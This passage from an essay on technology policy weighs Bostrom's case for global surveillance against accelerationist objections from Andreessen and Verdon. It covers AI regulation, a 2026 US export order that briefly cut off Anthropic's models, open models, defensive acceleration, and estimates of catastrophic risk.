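The accelerationists' best evidence is Bostrom's suggestion that states could build the surveillance system early and leave most of it switched off, so that it is ready if a danger appears without warning. Bostrom himself calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". He also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. Sanchez wrote that officials might respect the rule for many years, but the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if the wrong people ever got hold of it.

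A permanent system would have to avoid serious abuse under every future government. If the chance of a serious abuse were 1 in 200 each year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. A small annual risk of a black ball can also add up to a large one over time, and nobody knows either rate.

Bostrom offers two replies. The first is to design the system so that it can operate only if several independent parties consent, and so that each official sees only what the task requires. If three parties had to consent and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three were corrupt would be 1 in 1,000. But if one ruling party appoints all three, that chance rises towards 1 in 10, and aspiring dictators tend to replace independent officials early.

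His other reply is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more brutal one begun in a panic. This is plausible, because governments have often passed sweeping security laws soon after an attack. But the careful project would also leave a working system of control for the next panicked government to use. Bostrom adds that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

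Bostrom concedes that surveillance could empower intolerant majorities as well as despots. A majority could impose its views on every part of life, since people with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. If a bad enough ideology took hold in a world government, he writes, that could be "game over for political progress".

Andreessen's manifesto touches on the same fear by including the "Universal and Homogeneous State" in its list of enemies. The idea comes from the philosopher Alexandre Kojève, who thought history would end in one worldwide state whose citizens all recognized each other as equals. Kojève's friend and critic Leo Strauss replied that a thinker can flee an ordinary tyrant but would have nowhere to go under a universal one. Bostrom's scheme needs much less uniformity than Kojève's state, but Strauss's point also applies to it, because a surveillance system that left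 one safe haven would fail at its purpose.

Bostrom and the accelerationists fear many of the same things. His later proposal for AI is also much milder than the general solution he described in 2019. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) suggests that companies should develop human-level AI and sell shares to investors around the world, within rules set by a government.

### Baptists and bootleggers

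The argument about motives starts from Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited because it closed their legal competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle later used the pair to explain why some regulations attract such odd coalitions. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved vendors from start-ups and open-source projects. He claims that the bootleggers win even when the Baptists are right.

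His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the same banks are now much larger, but that does not show that the act caused their growth. JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008, two years before the act passed. Regulatory capture is still a common problem, and large firms can afford paperwork more easily than small ones.

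The suspicion Andreessen raises about motives also applies to him. His firm invests in start-ups, and Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century* says the firm wants to "kneecap" big companies like OpenAI. That doesn't make him wrong, and he himself says that impugning motives is not enough and that the arguments need an answer on their merits.

Verdon's version is more about power than money. He told Hsu that any concentration of power attracts people who want power, and that they exploit other people's good intentions to get it. He thinks Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a good person, but fears that somebody less honest could take over the company and its AI. He expects that if the people he calls doomers got their way, a world government would absorb the top laboratories and use a single AI to manufacture the public's consent, making democracy an illusion.

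This is a reasonable argument against a world monopoly on AI but a weaker one against modest rules, and Verdon partly concedes this. He said he used to favour pure decentralization but now thinks some balance is right. He reasons that since little information reaches the top, only a little control should come back down, as when a central bank sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. For now he would still prefer no AI regulation.

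American law in December 2026 fits the regulatory capture argument poorly. SB 53, in force since January, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, impose their main duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish safety frameworks, and both states require reports of serious incidents. Start-ups below the threshold escape most of these duties, so the laws seem poorly suited to protecting incumbents from them. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. Neither law requires developers to obtain a licence or provides for surveillance of private citizens. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but that is consistent with either commercial self-interest or sincere concern about safety.

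The White House accord of September 2026 looks more like what Andreessen feared. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards are due in January. A few large companies working with the government could easily end up with standards that suit them. But the accord is voluntary and does not stop anyone else from selling AI. The risk of capture would grow if officials later made the standards a condition of doing business.

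None of this brings a world authority closer. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the United Nations that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. Six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The United States did not, although The Next Web reported that the text sets no common limits on risk. The government has rejected global rules much more firmly than it has rejected using its own power over AI.

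### One letter to one company

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models. The company needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

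The reasons for the export controls remain unclear. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, relays a Reuters report that Lutnick warned in a letter of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable's help with certain cybersecurity tasks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* records that the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026). Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the department never explained the controls.

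Here the accelerationists' fear of arbitrary power looks justified. One official used a letter that the government had not published to decide who on Earth could use a product. But Lutnick's power came from export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, rather than from an AI safety law. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls his use of them unprecedented. The administration that issued the order was not a government of doomers either. Verdon told Hsu that he was aligned with it and thought its AI policy had so far been good. The case also resembles, on a small scale, what Bostrom said about superpowers, because a government that wants no global authority over AI imposed a worldwide restriction by itself.

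The order also counts against Andreessen's claim that only totalitarian means could contain AI. The government took two of the world's most capable models away from every customer without such means, because one company held the weights. It could not have done the same with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Verdon concluded that concentration had backfired on Anthropic. If OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had owned models as strong as Mythos, he said, "we wouldn't be having this conversation". That is doubtful, because competition between firms under the same government does little to limit that government's power over them. More competitors would have given customers an alternative while Mythos was offline, but Lutnick could have written to three American companies almost as easily as to one.

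### Power in private hands

Critics reply that acceleration also concentrates power, but in companies. Programmable Mutter argues that start-ups cannot afford the enormous cost of training their own large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They depend on the few firms that can, and those firms control access. If that is right, removing regulation would not produce the open contest that accelerationists want. A company that sets the terms on which everyone else uses AI would have some of the powers that accelerationists fear in a state, and voters could not remove its managers.

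Andreessen answers that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to as many people as possible. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and used the money to build cheaper cars, and he expects AI companies to compete just as hard for the mass market. In the manifesto he also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, with the rest going to society.

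Both points concern who benefits, but the critics are asking who is in charge. A company could keep 2 per cent of the value of a service and still be able to switch it off. Mythos's customers may have been getting excellent value on 11 June, but they had no say in what happened the next day. Andreessen's claim in the manifesto that markets prevent monopolies and cartels is also too strong for an industry in which training a model is very expensive and copying it is cheap. A firm with many customers can spread the training cost more thinly than a newcomer can, which favours a few large suppliers even if no regulator helps them.

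Verdon takes the problem of private control more seriously. He told Hsu that he wants several strong laboratories, and he named open-source AI as an imperfect way to spread power among many more people. He would also like something like the Second Amendment, the American right to bear arms, for AI computing power. He said that people should own and control a personal AI, though not everyone needs a supercomputer in the basement, and that the gap between individuals and the largest players should be smaller.

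Open models answer part of the charge. A company that can run a published model on its own machines doesn't need a supplier's permission, and a supplier with open competitors is less able to raise prices or impose its views. But somebody still has to pay for training and decide to give the result away, and a firm that publishes one model can keep the next one private. Publication is also irreversible. If Anthropic had published Mythos's weights, Lutnick could not have withdrawn the model, and Anthropic could not have withdrawn it either if somebody had started using it to design a pathogen.

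## The objection that open competition protects better

The core of the accelerationists' third objection is that people attacked with powerful models can use powerful models to defend themselves. Accelerationists accept that some people will misuse technology, but they think more technology in more hands protects better than central control. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen argues that the capabilities that make AI dangerous when criminals use it also make it powerful for the people who stop them. He knows of no proposed misuse of AI that isn't already a crime. He wants people to use AI for cyberdefence, biological defence and hunting terrorists rather than restrict it. To counter faked videos, he suggests cryptographic signatures that let people check what is genuine.

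In notes on Andreessen's essay, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs asks who would do all this if government is supposed to stay out. The question is a little unfair, because Andreessen's closing plan gives the job to governments working with private companies. He does oppose rules that slow down AI developers, and he wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI.

His confidence rests on a larger claim in the manifesto, that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. Andreessen lists electric light for darkness, heating for cold and vaccines for pandemics. But a terrorist, unlike darkness or cold, would look for ways around a defense. Solutions can also arrive late. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine that December, when the official death toll was about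 1.5 million.

Bostrom agrees that protective inventions can end a period of vulnerability, but he doubts that they always will. He suggests that adequate protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls a cheap, simple method of causing catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". He calls the recipe "dominant" if it is extremely hard to defend against, no matter what else people have invented. He thinks people could probably protect themselves from a dominant recipe only by not developing the science that leads to it.

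Verdon also argues, according to the crypto exchange MEXC, that broad competition spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. This is a good argument when the threat is a would-be ruler, since a company that tried to seize control with its AI would face rivals with AIs nearly as good. But a balance of power restrains only people who have something to lose, so it would not deter the apocalyptic residual.

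Competition can also create danger. Bostrom points out that a developer racing towards superintelligence may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A viewer's notes, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, record that Verdon granted that some technologies might have to be banned when pressed by Leahy, an AI safety campaigner.

### Eight thousand attackers

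By Bostrom's guess, at least 8,300 people worldwide cannot be deterred. The damage they do depends on how many of them get the means, how much harm each can cause, and what share of them defenders stop. Suppose one in ten gets the means and makes one attempt, for 830 attempts in total, and each successful attack kills 2 million people.

| Share of attempts that defenders stop | Average number of successful attacks | Average deaths | Chance that at least one attack succeeds |
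|---|---|---|---|
| None | 830 | 1.7 billion | 100% |
| 90% | 83 | 166 million | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 8.3 | 17 million | 99.98% |
| 99.9% | 0.83 | 1.7 million | 56% |
| 99.99% | 0.083 | 166,000 | 8% |

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is now about 1.2 billion deaths. Defenders who stopped only a third of the attacks with this weapon would keep deaths below that threshold. If they stopped 99 per cent, the result would still be horrifying, but civilization would survive. Andreessen's decentralized defence could be enough without anyone having to wear a camera.

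If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, only the last column, the chance of at least one success, matters. Defenders who stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts would still be more likely than not to let at least one through. The last column is calculated as if the attempts were independent, and the chance would be lower if they tended to succeed or fail together.

The number of attempts may also be far too high. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, and al-Qaeda both sought biological weapons, but neither caused mass deaths with them. Bostrom reasonably takes their interest as a sign that somebody would use an easier weapon. Their failure suggests that the difficulty of getting the means has protected people so far. If only one in 1,000 of the 8,300 got the means, there would be about eight attempts, and defenders who stopped 99 per cent would face an 8 per cent chance of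 failing at least once, instead of near certainty. Open defence therefore works much better alongside limits on access, such as closely monitored DNA synthesis. Andreessen rejects such limits on access to AI models.

Bostrom expected little from halving the apocalyptic residual, but the same reasoning makes imperfect defence look quite valuable. Stopping 99 per cent of attacks reduces the number that succeed by two orders of magnitude. If the scenarios that would now prove fatal are spread evenly over six orders of magnitude in the number of successful attacks they require, that averts a third of them. If they are spread over three, it averts two-thirds. In the remaining scenarios, a few attackers, or just one, would be enough.

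The residual may also grow or shrink. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of it. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering in China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, oppressive surveillance would create some of the attackers it was supposed to catch. A novel is weak evidence for this, but treating the number of attackers as fixed is also an assumption.

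### Hackers and pathogens

Cyberattacks in 2026 tested defence by many in practice. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. They used familiar methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

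According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven a day in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026).

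The British finding supports Andreessen, because the defences exist and don't require a world government. However, the Japanese figures suggest that many organizations had not put adequate defences in place, and defences don't stop attacks unless people use them. The attackers' use of open models also weakens the case for leaving those models unrestricted, although criminals who buy resold access could manage without them.

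Biology differs from computing in ways that help both sides. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines within hours, and a firm with good backups can restore its data. Health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time, and deaths can't be reversed. If infections doubled every week, 100 cases would become about 2 million in 100 days, so even a vaccine developed several times faster than the first Covid-19 vaccines would come late. Vaccines can also fail. Nielsen gives the example of mousepox, which researchers accidentally made much deadlier and later work made lethal even to vaccinated mice.

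But a computer attack can consist entirely of code, which AI can write and run, whereas making a pathogen takes physical work that often goes wrong. Two studies illustrate the gap between answering questions about laboratory work and doing it. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asked difficult questions about practical laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial by the research group Active Site, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance.

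The trial is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025, but much less so about trained biologists or the far stronger models of December 2026. The trial's best estimate was also that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

### What a clean record can show

Nobody has yet released a pathogen that killed billions, and people have often been wrong to fear new technology. Andreessen cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old panics about inventions such as electric light, cars and radio. Jacobs objects that the archive leaves out the people whose warnings were correct. Even a complete archive would not show whether the urn holds a black ball, because humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence that it doesn't. If the risk of drawing one were 5 per cent per decade, humanity would have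 had a 66 per cent chance of surviving the eight decades since 1945, compared with 100 per cent if there were no risk. Survival therefore raises the odds that there is no risk, rather than a 5 per cent risk, by a factor of only about 1.5. Most of those decades also passed before many people could edit a genome.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that a catastrophe could be easy to cause even if it has never happened by accident, because accidents produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the science can look for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then a chemist makes a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium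 burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the sands. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, but the example shows how a vulnerable world could look safe to its inhabitants.

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is just as hard to refute because it covers every technology people might ever invent, and the next one could be harmful however many harmless ones came before it. Even finding a cheap weapon of mass destruction would not prove the hypothesis, because the weapon might not make devastation extremely likely. Andreessen asks people who fear killer AI, "What is the testable hypothesis?" That is a fair question for Bostrom too, but Andreessen's claim that technology can solve every material problem is no easier to test.

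Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis" is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view. Under this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are today. Nielsen treats the two views as regions on a continuum, and both could be false if, for instance, there is a moderate chance of inventing such capabilities. He thinks many technologists assume the friendly hypothesis without arguing for it.

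Ćirković would map possible technologies in advance, so that people could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. That might help with broad areas of research, but a detailed map would also help an attacker. Nielsen admits that, as a scientist, he is tempted to prove that recipes for ruin exist, but he thinks scientists should resist the temptation.

### The price of waiting

People who can't tell which world they live in still have to decide how fast to develop AI. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. Devastation by Bostrom's definition would kill at least 1.2 billion people. With those numbers, a year's delay would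 prevent about as many deaths, on average, as it caused if it lowered the chance of devastation by half a percentage point. Andreessen leaves out the deaths that delay might prevent. By his reasoning, rushing out a system that somebody uses to kill millions would also be murder.

Bostrom takes the harm of delay seriously. In a footnote to the 2019 paper he describes a "bleeding world hypothesis", under which the world is already losing a great deal of value as time passes, for example because people are dying of old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only the interests of people alive today, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, though in many of his models it is best to pause briefly before full deployment. Someone who also cares about future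 generations would accept much less risk of extinction, because extinction would prevent them from existing.

The harm from delay also depends on which uses of AI are held up. A rule that kept models from helping to design pathogens need not delay an AI that reads X-rays. In other cases the same knowledge is both useful and dangerous, as the mathematician John von Neumann warned in 1955 when he wrote that no one could separate "the lions from the lambs".

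### The precautionary principle

Andreessen's main example of deadly delay is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle, which in its strict form forbids anything not shown to be safe. He claims the principle was invented to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power.

The history does not support him. Scholars usually trace the precautionary principle to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, where officials developed it mainly to deal with air pollution. West Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959 had already required operators to take precautions against damage, but one of its stated purposes was to promote nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear power later used precautionary arguments, which may be what he has in mind. In the United States, rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had sharply cut reactor orders before the Three Mile Island accident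 in 1979.

He is right that avoiding nuclear power led to more deaths. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by 2009, mostly by avoiding pollution from coal. More reactors would have saved more people. But a reactor accident, however terrible, does limited damage, so a society can compare it with the damage from coal and learn from it. Bostrom is worried about inventions whose damage would not be limited in this way.

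The strict principle is also self-defeating, because nobody can show that forbidding a technology is safe either. The 1992 Rio Declaration has a milder version, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Bostrom's argument requires no more than this milder version, since he rejects a general halt to technology and makes the case for surveillance depend on how probable the VWH is.

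### Building the defences first

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin proposes a middle course called "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving attackers much help. Examples are devices that disinfect indoor air, faster vaccine development and nasal sprays that block transmission. According to 80,000 Hours, both Andreessen and a well-known account that warns AI could kill everyone praised the essay. Buterin's proposal resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but he puts more weight on decentralization because he also fears whoever would control a central defence.

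Buterin and Verdon debated the two approaches in April 2026. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes d/acc as accelerating more carefully than e/acc, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. The crypto news site Coinlive reports that Buterin thought human-level AI would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four, though he did not oppose it. On the assumptions used above, the four-year delay would lead to about 25 million deaths, and would be worth it if it lowered the chance of devastation by two percentage points. Buterin's case therefore depends on people using the extra time to build defences.

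Nielsen thinks neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out who would pay for those defences. Clean air in a station protects every passenger, including those who paid nothing, so companies have too little reason to provide it. He suggests new financial instruments for funding such goods, and perhaps a tax on AI companies for the harm they cause to others. Such a tax is fairly easy to justify for harm that has already happened, but it is much harder to set for a catastrophe that may never happen, and a company could not pay for the damage if it did.

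Nielsen also thinks people may discover recipes no defence can stop, so he does not dismiss surveillance. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while leaving everyone at least as free as they are today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, using mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged that there are obvious improvements to try, since governments designed most past surveillance systems with little outside oversight and no competition. He also notes that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, but seems to have done people far less harm.

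But Apple can't arrest anyone, and a system that suppressed threats would need the power to do so or the help of someone who had it. Nielsen accepts that the design would take much more work. Laboratories that test sewage for new pathogens already do a small part of what he wants, since they can detect a disease without identifying anyone who has it. However, they detect it only after people have caught it.
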